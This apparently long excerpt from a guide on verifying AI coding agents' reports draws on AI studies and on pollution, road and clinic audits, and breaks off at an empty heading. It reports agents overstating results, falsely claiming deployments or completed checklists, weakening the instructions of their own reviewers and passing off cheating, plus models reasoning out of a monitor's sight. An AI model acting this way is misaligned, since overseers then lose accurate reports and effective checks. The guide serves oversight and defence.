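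The next step is to find evidence for each claim. The evidence has to concern the same thing, version and conditions as the claim. For example, a test that passed before the agent's last edit does not show that the final version passes.

The overseer then marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. Suppose an agent reports that it has fixed a crash that happened when customers uploaded large photos, that all 310 tests pass, and that the new version is online.

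| Claim | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| All 310 tests pass | After the last edit, the agent ran the full set of tests and all 310 passed | Supported |
| The new version is online | The server is healthy but is still running the old version | Contradicted |
| The crash no longer happens | The agent changed the code that handles photos but never tried a large one | Unsupported |

The second row resembles a real case in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). An agent reported that its fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check referred to an earlier version, and the old program was still running.

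Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from SWE-chat against the transcripts and found that 37.24% of the reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Tang and colleagues also used SWE-chat, as did Transluce, so this finding does not independently confirm their results.

The researchers separately examined 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after real edits and successful tests. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent said the plugin should start normally, but it froze when the user tried it with the real program. Only 3.8% of the claims misstated whether or when the agent had done something, or what that action had changed. The sample probably over-represents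 failures that users notice, since a user is more likely to object to a frozen plugin than to an unread file. Even so, an overseer who only confirmed that the commands had run would have missed most of these problems.

The overseer should therefore ask different questions about different claims. If the agent says the work is finished, the overseer should ask which required results the evidence covers, and under what conditions. If the claim is about a test, they should ask which version the agent tested. If it is a count, they should check the full list. One agent said the number of pending tasks had risen from six to 14 when it had added only four. If the agent explains why something failed, the overseer should ask what rules out the other possible causes.

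"Unsupported" is the hardest mark to apply. Under Transluce's definition of overselling, a missing test is enough to count against a claim that something works. A warning excuses the agent only if it names the specific gap, so "let me know if you have any issues" doesn't count. Yang and colleagues required more than a missing test. They accepted one agent's claim that installing some software had created a particular file, because the installation succeeded and normally creates that file. Transluce's stricter rule suits claims that a product release depends on, but applying it to every routine detail would produce many pointless alarms.

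Checking each claim against a long transcript takes time, so overseers may want an AI model to do the first pass. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find any unfaithful claims in a report, and it caught 60% of those human annotators had identified. A more structured version, with guidance on common types of false claim, caught 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software to make the search easier for people. The software runs alongside an agent and saves an unchanged copy of the agent's transcript. An AI model then groups each command with its output and draws labelled links between the agent's actions, the files it produced, the checks it ran and its final claims. A reviewer can start with a claim and follow the links back to the original records.

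In one of their two examples, an agent added a route-finding function to a software library. Its tests passed, but the agent later noticed that the function mishandled missing locations, so it fixed the function and tested again. The final report mentioned one successful test run, while the linked records showed which behaviour each run had covered. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether LEDGER helps reviewers find more errors, and they warn that the model can draw the wrong links. A link may therefore be missing even when the evidence exists, which is a reason to check the transcript.

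### What a finished paper conceals

Collecting this evidence can seem unnecessary when a document is polished. For *Into the Unknown*, ten scientists proposed 15 follow-up studies to existing papers, most of them from US national laboratories, and set conditions a good study would have to meet. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 papers in total. GPT-6 Astra then graded each submission using the paper and the agent's code and logs.

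Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 of these, the paper did not match its code; in 85, the reported numbers contradicted the evidence; and in 68, the agent claimed work it had not done. Many had more than one of these defects. Only two contained results that the agent had typed into the code and presented as computed.

The standard was strict, since a submission failed if it missed a single item. But 104 would still have failed with a pass mark of 90%. All 21 submissions that passed came from three agents: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The total also depends on the judge. On a sample of 30 submissions, a second AI judge passed twice as many as the first.

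Lee and colleagues did not ask anyone to grade the papers without the code and logs, so we don't know how many defects a careful reader would have caught from the paper alone. Some would have been visible to such a reader, such as a conclusion that did not follow from the paper's own results, but finding contradictions between a paper and its code requires looking at the code.

Finding a number in the agent's files isn't enough to support a claim either. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of these submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, a paper might report 91% accuracy for a new method when that figure came from an earlier run on easier data. A program that only checked whether each number appeared in the files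 would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

The researchers built a program that also compares the words around a number with the labels on the possible sources. It confirmed 85 claims, only about a quarter of those it examined, and human annotators agreed with it on 78 of them. The annotators could trace most of the claims it did not confirm, so an overseer who treated every unconfirmed number as false would have rejected more good numbers than bad ones.

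### When the records are incomplete or false

Transcripts are not always enough to check an agent's claims. Yang and colleagues began with 395 disputed claims and had to leave 56 unresolved because the records did not show what state the work had been in. A transcript may show that an agent changed a server setting, for example, but nobody can check the effect if someone has since replaced the server. The overseer can avoid some of these gaps by saving a copy of the files and settings when the agent delivers its report.

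Records can also be false. If an agent can edit its own logs, they belong in the second row of the table, no matter which program created them. The overseer should keep the logs somewhere the agent cannot write to. *Assay* (2026) describes a tool that cryptographically signs each entry in a log of evidence about software changes. In a supervised setup, the program that carries out the agent's commands holds the key, and the agent never sees it. Altering an entry without the key makes its signature invalid. But a signature can't show that an entry was true when the program recorded it, so a faked screenshot could have a valid one.

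Many models also write out some of their reasoning before they act, and an overseer can search it for signs that a report is false. This check is becoming less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

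One reason is that models can do more thinking without writing it down. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes.

Visible reasoning is more useful for refuting a report than for confirming it. If an agent writes in its reasoning that it could not open a file, then reports that it read the file, the overseer has good reason to reject the claim. Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that the report is true, because the agent wrote that text too and may have left out something important.

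## Choosing who checks the report

The choice of who compares the report with the evidence affects what the check reveals. The checkers who are easiest to arrange are usually closest to the work, so they have the most reason to approve it or are the most likely to see it as the agent does.

| Checker | What it costs | How it may depend on the agent | How the dependence would show |
|---|---|---|---|
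| The agent itself | Almost nothing | It did the work and wrote the report | It mentions a gap only when someone asks |
| A lead agent checking its subagents | A little computing time | It cannot finish until they do, and may see only their summaries | It repeats their figures without opening any files |
| A separate AI model | More computing time, and care in writing its instructions | It may believe the agent's account or make the same mistakes | Its verdict becomes harsher when the overseer hides the agent's report |
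| The overseer's staff | Hours or days of expert time | They may have chosen the agent or promised the result to a customer | They approve more work as a deadline approaches |
| An outside body | Weeks or months, and access to confidential material | The organisation it checks may choose it, pay it or control what it publishes | Criticism disappears between the draft and the published version |

Asking the agent is worthwhile even though it is a poor judge of its own work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who ran Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long and difficult tasks, found that agents that had claimed to be finished would typically admit they weren't when asked whether they had completed all their instructions. In one case, an agent ran a script to set up some computers, saw it fail and reported that the job was done. It acknowledged the failure only after Greenblatt noticed that the computers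 weren't set up properly and asked about it.

Greenblatt also made agents work through a checklist and declare that they had completed it before they could stop, and some declared this falsely. A second assurance that everything is finished therefore adds little to the first. An admission that work is unfinished is useful, because the agent has little to gain by inventing a gap.

A lead agent can check its subagents' work more easily than its own, but it may pass on their claims without verifying them, a problem Anthropic has acknowledged in Claude Opus 5. The overseer should ask for the subagents' transcripts along with the lead agent's summary, so that the next checker can start from the original records.

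### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how a checker's position affects its honesty comes from pollution regulation rather than aid. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must have an audit every year. Auditors visit in three different seasons, measure the pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. The state's High Court created the system in 1996 with several safeguards. Auditors must renew their certificates every two years, can lose them for filing inaccurate reports, and may not audit the same factory more than three years in a row. But the factory chooses and pays the auditor.

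For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Under the existing one, factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

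The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. A random half entered a new scheme for 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, or independent repeat measurements, on 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks.

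In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit. The least accurate quarter received 35,000, and the rest 40,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers back-checked some plants under the old system too, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant that includes soot and dust, and that 73% were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the back-checks, only 19% were in that range and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

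Part of this gap may not have been the auditors' fault, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day, whereas the back-checks were a surprise. But the back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, and plants are unlikely to have made themselves look dirtier for an audit. Many auditors therefore seem to have written down a safe number without measuring anything.

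The new scheme reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the new scheme. The same firms reported differently depending on who had hired them and whether anyone was likely to check, so the scheme did not simply attract more honest auditors.

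Pollution also fell. In a survey about six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new scheme than at plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for some of this difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

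The improvement was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits the way the regulator imposed penalties. It seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for slightly exceeding a limit, but it made such threats more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports changed how plants behaved where the regulator was likely to act on the reports.

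More frequent inspections achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues for one of the study's funders, describes another part of the experiment, in which government inspectors roughly doubled their visits, from two to four a year. The regulator cited more plants for violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution.

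### Why the parts of the scheme belong together

The Gujarat experiment can't show whether an overseer could succeed by copying only the cheapest part of the scheme, because every plant in the scheme received the whole package. There were too few plants to test each part separately.

Duflo and colleagues also had reasons to expect each part to be weak on its own. Auditors who received a higher fee could keep the extra money and write the same reports if nobody checked their readings. Back-checks would do less if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in customers. Assigning auditors at random would not help much if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

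Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus, which began a year after the other changes. Reported pollution had been falling at plants in the new scheme, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus started. This evidence is weaker than the randomised comparison because the bonus began at all these plants at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump.

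The researchers roughly estimated that the scheme cost $1,300 per plant, including pollution-control equipment the plants bought, and produced benefits of $7,300 per plant. They warned that the back-checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors if the scheme had lasted longer. Each year, about 30% of the plants in the new scheme submitted no audit report, and under the old system the dirtiest plants may have been especially likely not to submit one. An overseer who checks only the submitted reports can therefore miss the worst cases.

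An overseer who uses an AI model as a reviewer can copy most of the package. The overseer, rather than the agent, should choose the reviewer and write its instructions, and should set the reviewing budget in advance. A person can then back-check a random share of the reviewer's verdicts, including the favourable ones, and the overseer can replace a reviewer that does badly.

But the auditors in Gujarat already knew how to measure pollution, and the problem was mostly that they had little reason to do it honestly. An AI reviewer has no customer to please, but it may still approve false claims because the agent's report is persuasive.

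### How AI reviewers go wrong

Greenblatt's experience suggests that AI agents should not appoint their own auditors either. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the reviews much less critical. Greenblatt tentatively attributes this to a general habit of downplaying problems, which agents may have learned in training.

When Greenblatt told reviewers not to trust the agent's own description, they gave a reasonable picture in fairly simple cases. In harder cases, the description still sometimes convinced them that the agent had achieved something it had not. This occasionally happened even when the instructions told them to look for the exact kind of cheating the agent had done. Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them to look for it.

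A reviewer's rating could also be a poor measure of how much an agent had achieved, partly because agents that cheated got less done but produced more impressive results. This makes it risky to run several agents on the same task and keep the work with the highest rating. Greenblatt asked an agent to combine several solutions to a task that involved improving a score. One solution openly relied on cheating, and the agent included it without a clear warning. When Greenblatt asked about cheating, the agent identified the cheating immediately.

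These are one researcher's observations, without counts, and mostly concern two models that newer ones have replaced. Greenblatt also gave the agents unusually hard tasks. But the advice to tell reviewers what to look for fits the results of Yang and colleagues, whose AI checker caught many more false claims when it had a structured method and guidance on the common types.

It may also help to withhold the agent's report from the reviewer at first. The overseer can give the reviewer the task, the changed files and the test results, ask it to describe what the agent has done, and only then show it the report. Any achievement that appears in the report but not in the reviewer's description needs checking. The overseer can also test a reviewer by giving one copy of it the report from the start and withholding the report from another. If the first copy judges the work much more favourably, the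 report is probably influencing it.

### When two reviewers make the same mistake

A second reviewer may catch false claims that the first one missed. If each reviewer misses 20% of false claims and their mistakes are independent, only 4% will get past both.

Now suppose that 15% of false claims are written so persuasively that they fool every reviewer, and that each reviewer independently misses about 6% of the rest. Each still misses 20% overall, but together they miss a little over 15%. Adding eight more reviewers would hardly reduce this, because none of them would catch the persuasive claims.

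*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that they share many errors. On one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors. But the most accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies, so choosing a reviewer from another company is sensible but does not guarantee independence.

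Shared errors can also bias a judge towards similar models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reported that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for differences in ability. This can happen even when the judge doesn't recognise that a similar model produced the work, because a judge that has learned the same falsehood as the agent will mark the agent's mistake as correct.

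Both studies used models that are now old, but the problem also affects how we should read newer results. GPT-6 Astra graded the AI-written papers that Lee and colleagues studied, and it was one of only three agents whose papers passed. Another of the three was also an OpenAI model. The two OpenAI models may have written the most honest papers, or the judge may have graded work like its own more leniently.

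OverclaimBench, the set of file-review tests described earlier, gives a more reassuring example. Its judge, a Claude model, found more overclaims by Claude Sonnet 5 than by any other model. The judge could still have favoured Claude models, but its task left little room for that, because it had to compare a report's claims with a list of files the agent had not touched. A judge asked whether a paper is sound has much more freedom. An overseer can reduce the risk of favouritism by asking reviewers narrow questions about evidence and by testing them on reports whose mistakes the overseer already knows.

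Human staff can catch some errors that AI models share, but people are easy to mislead. Wen and colleagues found that students accepted more incorrect programs after the model that wrote them had been through training. Staff should check claims on which two AI reviewers disagree and a random sample of claims that both accepted, because the reviewers won't disagree about an error they both miss.

### Who checks the overseer

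The overseer may also want to believe the report. A manager who chose the agent and promised a customer the work by Friday has a reason not to check the report closely, as World Bank staff may have when they rate their own projects. If the overseer also decides what the customer learns, someone else may need to check the overseer.

AI companies use their most capable agents internally, decide how closely to monitor them, and then tell the public about the risks. In early 2026, METR piloted an outside assessment of four of these companies. The companies gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored their models, and they had no right to veto the public report, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

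But the companies kept other kinds of control. Each could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

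METR also explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. This influenced its decision to offer the silent exit and made it less willing to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but a report would be too favourable if equally weak praise stayed in. METR stands by its conclusions, but says future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

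### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they were worried about trade secrets.

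Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists its expectations of evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team of six METR staff with company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions but can require the team to remove some sensitive information.

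Those removals can be large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI was speeding up research at the company. It opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

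METR's access still let it find something that the public could not have found. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version of the same report and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

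Anthropic's public claim had some support, since the company thought its central estimate, just under two, was more likely to be too high than too low. But in the private report, Anthropic also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The public wording was accurate but gave readers a poor idea of how close the estimate was to the threshold, much as an agent's report can leave out a gap without making a false statement. METR could point this out only because it had access to the private report and permission to discuss this part of it.

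Not everyone accepts METR as an independent check. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

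The terms that Anthropic announced a month after Gyges wrote do not remove the problem of authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But a bank can't send its supervisors away for being too critical, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. The effect of the social ties is harder to judge. METR disclosed the redactions and criticised the "less than two" wording, which is some evidence that the ties have not silenced it, but readers can't compare its conclusions with the evidence that Anthropic removed.

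OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November) names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

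A review with a limited scope can still cover important questions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, examining models during training, testing and internal use. Apollo had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who test only the finished model do so too late, because some of the most serious risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, long before its release.

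Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This right is valuable for any checker because, when an assessment finds nothing wrong, readers need to know whether the assessors looked everywhere or saw only what the company chose to show them.

These arrangements solve only some of the problems that the Gujarat scheme solved. Anthropic's rule against financial dependence removes one motive for leniency, but each company still chose its own assessors and agreed with them on what they could see. A regulator could go further by assigning assessors itself, paying them from a common fund and having a second body repeat some of their work.

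Most overseers of AI agents will never need an outside assessor on this scale. For an important job, a colleague from another department can check the overseer's decision if they don't report to the overseer and can open the saved files and transcripts. If the overseer has to withhold something confidential, the colleague should be free to tell the customer that something is missing and whether it could change the conclusion.

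## Deciding how many claims to check, and when

Some checks are quick enough for the overseer to apply to every claim. In the invented example from earlier, an agent reports after six days that it has moved 400 of 400 software modules to a new library. A script can search all 400 for direct uses of the old library in a few seconds. But a module may also use the old library indirectly, through other code, and checking for that could take a person half an hour per module. Checking all 400 would then take 200 hours, so the overseer needs to check a sample.

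### How large the sample should be

Suppose a share *p* of the claims is false, and a checker picks *n* of them at random. Each pick has a 1 − *p* chance of being true, so the chance that all *n* are true is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false claim is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one claim in ten is false, checking ten claims at random will find at least one false claim about 65% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes 29 checks, the smallest *n* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ is at most 0.05, where *p* is the share of claims that are false.

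| Share of claims that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance that 60 checks find one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 99.8% |
| 5% | 59 | 95% |
| 1% | 299 | 45% |

The length of the report has little effect on how many claims need checking, unless the sample covers a large part of the report. A sample of 59 works about as well for 40,000 claims as for 4,000. If the reports on 20 of the 400 modules (5%) are false, a random sample of 60 modules will include at least one false report about 96% of the time. The formula gives a slightly lower figure because it allows the checker to pick the same module twice.

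The checker has to pick modules at random for this to work. Suppose the modules sit in 20 folders of 20, and the agent skipped one whole folder. A random sample of 60 modules would expose the gap 96% of the time. Reviewing three complete folders, also 60 modules, would be more convenient but would expose it only 15% of the time. It is also best to draw the sample after the agent has reported, so that the agent can't know which modules will be checked.

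The formula holds only if the reviewer recognises every false claim they check. If 5% of the claims are false and the reviewer misses one in five of those, 60 checks will find at least one false claim 91% of the time, and it takes 74 checks to get back to 95%.

A report can contain false claims even if every claim in the sample is true. If the checker finds nothing wrong in *n* claims, the overseer can be 95% confident that the share of false claims is below about 3/*n*. (The 3 is approximately −ln 0.05.) With 60 clean checks, this limit is about 5%, so nearly 20 modules could still be falsely reported. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 clean checks.

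### Modules too important to sample

A random sample is a good way to find common faults, but it is likely to miss a single serious one. If only one of the 400 modules is false, a sample of 60 has a 15% chance of including it. The checker would have to examine 380 modules for a 95% chance.

Suppose 12 of the modules decide when to charge customers' cards, while the others produce reminders and internal reports. A mistake in one of the 12 could charge thousands of people on the wrong day, whereas a mistake in a reminder is a nuisance. The overseer should have someone check all 12, which would take about six hours, and draw the random 60 from the other 388. The overseer should also keep the two sets of results separate, because the 12 may be unusually difficult and mixing them into the sample could make the whole job look worse than it is.

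### Checking where faults are likely

The overseer can also focus checks on claims that are more likely to be false. Grover, Bauhoff and Friedman (2019), in *Using supervised learning to select audit targets in performance-based financing in health*, tested this idea with data from Zambia, where a pilot scheme paid clinics a bonus for each maternal or child health service they reported. They compared the 2013 reports of 140 clinics, including 35 outside the scheme, with the clinics' own registers and tally sheets. A clinic counted as over-reporting if its reported services would have earned at least 10% more than the services in those records. The comparison would not have caught a clinic that invented patients in its register.

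Each quarter, 15% to 23% of the clinics over-reported. Most clinics never did, but 58% of those that over-reported in the first quarter did so again in the second.

| How auditors choose clinics | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 18.8% | 15.0% | 22.6% | 20.0% |
| Half from the last quarter's offenders, half from the rest | – | 34.5% | 36.5% | 27.9% |
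| The last quarter's offenders first | – | 44.5% | 42.2% | 38.8% |
| A machine-learning model | 86.6% | 89.2% | 84.9% | 77.3% |

The best model was a Random Forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its results are probably too good, because its inputs included the verified figures, which an auditor wouldn't have before visiting a clinic. The percentages for random selection and for the models may not be comparable either. Those for random selection are the share of visited clinics that had over-reported, while Grover and colleagues define a model's accuracy as the share of all clinics it classified correctly. By that definition, a model that classified every clinic as honest would have scored 81% in the first quarter.

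To revisit past offenders, auditors need only the results of the previous round. This method found offenders at three times the rate of random selection in the second quarter and at about twice the rate in the next two. But auditors who visited only past offenders would never discover a clinic that had just started to over-report. If they also visit some clinics at random, they find fewer offenders at first but keep the list up to date. Grover and colleagues also suggest retraining a model on new random samples from time to time, because clinics may change their behaviour in response to the audits.

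Payment rates can also help identify which claims are more likely to be false. *Factors associated with overreporting based on community verification results* (Gorman, Arce and colleagues, 2025) examines a programme in Zimbabwe that paid for each circumcision performed to prevent HIV, with a higher rate for patients aged 15 to 29. Interviewers tried to contact 2,565 patients whose names came from clinic records. Of the 1,412 they interviewed, 19% did not plausibly confirm the procedure, and this was more common among patients in the age group with the higher rate.

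The other 45% of the patients never gave an interview. The odds of a missing interview were nearly three times as high for patients aged 15 to 29 as for younger ones. Some of the missing patients may have moved, and others may never have existed. An auditor who dropped them would lose some of the most suspicious cases. Likewise, if a checker can't test 15 of 60 sampled modules, the overseer has only 45 results and should treat the other 15 modules as unresolved, not as passed.

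An overseer checking an agent's report could start with modules that the agent edited without running a test afterwards, and with the kinds of claim that were false last time. Some checks should still be random, because the agent may fail in a way nobody has seen before.

### Auditing village roads in Indonesia

Checks can also prevent false reports. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme funded by a World Bank loan gave a typical village about $8,800. An elected village team bought the materials and hired the workers.

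The government's audit agency normally examined about 4% of these projects. In areas that Olken chose at random, every village in the study learned before construction began that the agency was certain to audit its road. The auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

To measure how much money had disappeared, Olken needed cost estimates that did not come from the villages. After construction, engineers dug ten small holes at random points in each road and measured the layers of material. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about their wages. Some sand always blows off a truck or sinks into the ground, so Olken's team built four short test roads to find out how much material disappears when nobody steals any. Olken counted the difference between the reported spending and the estimated cost as "missing."

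Missing spending averaged 27.7% in villages without a guaranteed audit and 19.2% in villages with one. The difference of 8.5 percentage points is just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.058). With smaller structures such as culverts included, the difference is similar (29.1% versus 19.9%) and statistically significant. One method of adjusting for differences between areas reduces the estimate for roads alone to 4.8 points. Based on all the analyses, Olken estimates the effect at about eight points.

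The threat of the audit seems to have caused the improvement. The agency audited one village in each chosen area during construction, to show that it was serious, and audited the others only after the engineers had taken their measurements. Olken found no significant difference between the two groups, so corrections that the auditors demanded during construction probably don't explain the improvement.

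Even in villages that were certain of an audit, almost a fifth of the money was missing. The auditors found at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but it was usually poor paperwork, such as a missing receipt, and seldom proof of theft. Officials may also have turned to favouritism in hiring, which the auditors did not examine. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. Only about 30% of all households surveyed had such work. Olken treats this as suggestive, since officials worried about an audit might instead have hired relatives they trusted to work hard.

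An audit cost about $335 per village and reduced missing spending by about $468. Olken suggests that auditing 25% or 50% of the projects might achieve most of the benefit of auditing them all, but his experiment compared only audit rates of 4% and 100%. The pollution experiment in Gujarat had good results with back-checks on 20% of readings, though it also changed several other things.

The Zambian scheme could help answer this question, because it told clinics, at random, that their chance of an audit was 10%, 30% or 100%. The trial's entry in ISRCTN, a public register of trials, lists the effect on the accuracy of reports as a research question, but Grover and colleagues used the audit probabilities only as an input to their models. The threat of an audit may have been weak in any case. According to Grover, Bauhoff and Friedman (2018), an earlier version of their study, the scheme planned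 outside checks every two quarters but carried them out only once.

### When villagers do the checking

Olken also tested whether villagers could monitor the spending themselves. Each project team had to explain its accounts at three public meetings. Normally only 30 to 50 people came, most of them from the village elite, because the village head decided whom to invite and villagers considered it rude to attend without a written invitation. In some villages, the researchers had 300 or 500 invitations sent out before each meeting. In others, they also attached an anonymous comment form to each invitation, and a member of the research team read out a summary of the comments at the meeting.

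The invitations increased attendance by about 40%. But the two approaches reduced missing spending by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance. Invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 points but did not reduce missing materials, which accounted for much more of the budget. One likely reason is that workers had a personal interest in checking their wages, while nobody in particular lost out when gravel disappeared. Comment forms seemed to work when schools sent them home with pupils, but not when neighbourhood heads distributed them, possibly to people who already supported the project.

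In a re-analysis also called *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) combined the invitations with the comment forms and separated the villages by whether they expected an audit. Average missing spending on roads was as follows.

| | No guaranteed audit | Guaranteed audit |
|---|---|---|
| No invitations | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Invitations through schools | 21.2% | 20.1% |
| Invitations through neighbourhood heads | 30.5% | 18.2% |

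Invitations sent through schools appear to have worked almost as well as an audit in villages that were not certain to be audited, but they added nothing in villages that were. The researchers argue that villagers saw less reason to take part when they knew professionals would check the accounts. In the published version, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2025) report that the effect of villagers' monitoring was more than 90% smaller in audited villages.

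This pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The table's cells average only about 80 villages each, and the researchers looked for the pattern years after the experiment. In the 2020 draft, the difference between audited and unaudited villages is significant only at the 10% level, and it is not significant in two alternative analyses. The explanation is uncertain too. Invitations led meetings to discuss more problems and take more action only in the unaudited villages, but the difference in attendance was small enough to be due to chance. A simpler possible explanation is that villagers can't save money that the fear of an audit has already protected.

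Gonzalez and colleagues calculate that the invitations were almost three times as cost-effective as the audits. However, they count only the time villagers spent at meetings, not the cost of printing and delivering hundreds of invitations.

The re-analysis gives overseers a reason not to assume that the benefits of two checks simply add up. A colleague who knows that an AI reviewer has read every line of an agent's work may read it less carefully.

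### Paying for each verified stage

The Indonesian villages received their money in instalments of 40%, 40% and 20%, and a village meeting had to approve the accounts before the next instalment arrived. Lenders such as the World Bank use a more formal version called disbursement-linked indicators. The lender and a government agree on a list of results, such as 100 new clinics in operation, and a payment for each. The lender pays only after a verifier confirms the result.

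Paying in stages limits how much money is at risk at any time, but it works only if the verification is good. In Indonesia, supporters of the village head could dominate the meetings that approved the accounts, and about 24% of the spending across all the villages was still missing. An all-or-nothing payment also gives a government a strong reason to exaggerate when it narrowly misses the target. If it has opened 95 of the 100 clinics, it loses the whole payment by reporting honestly. Paying a fixed amount for each verified clinic would reduce the incentive to exaggerate.

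An overseer can divide an agent's job in the same way, for example by letting it move 40 of 400 modules and checking those before it starts on the rest. If the agent has misunderstood what counts as moving a module, it will have made the mistake 40 times instead of 400.

### Checking while the agent works

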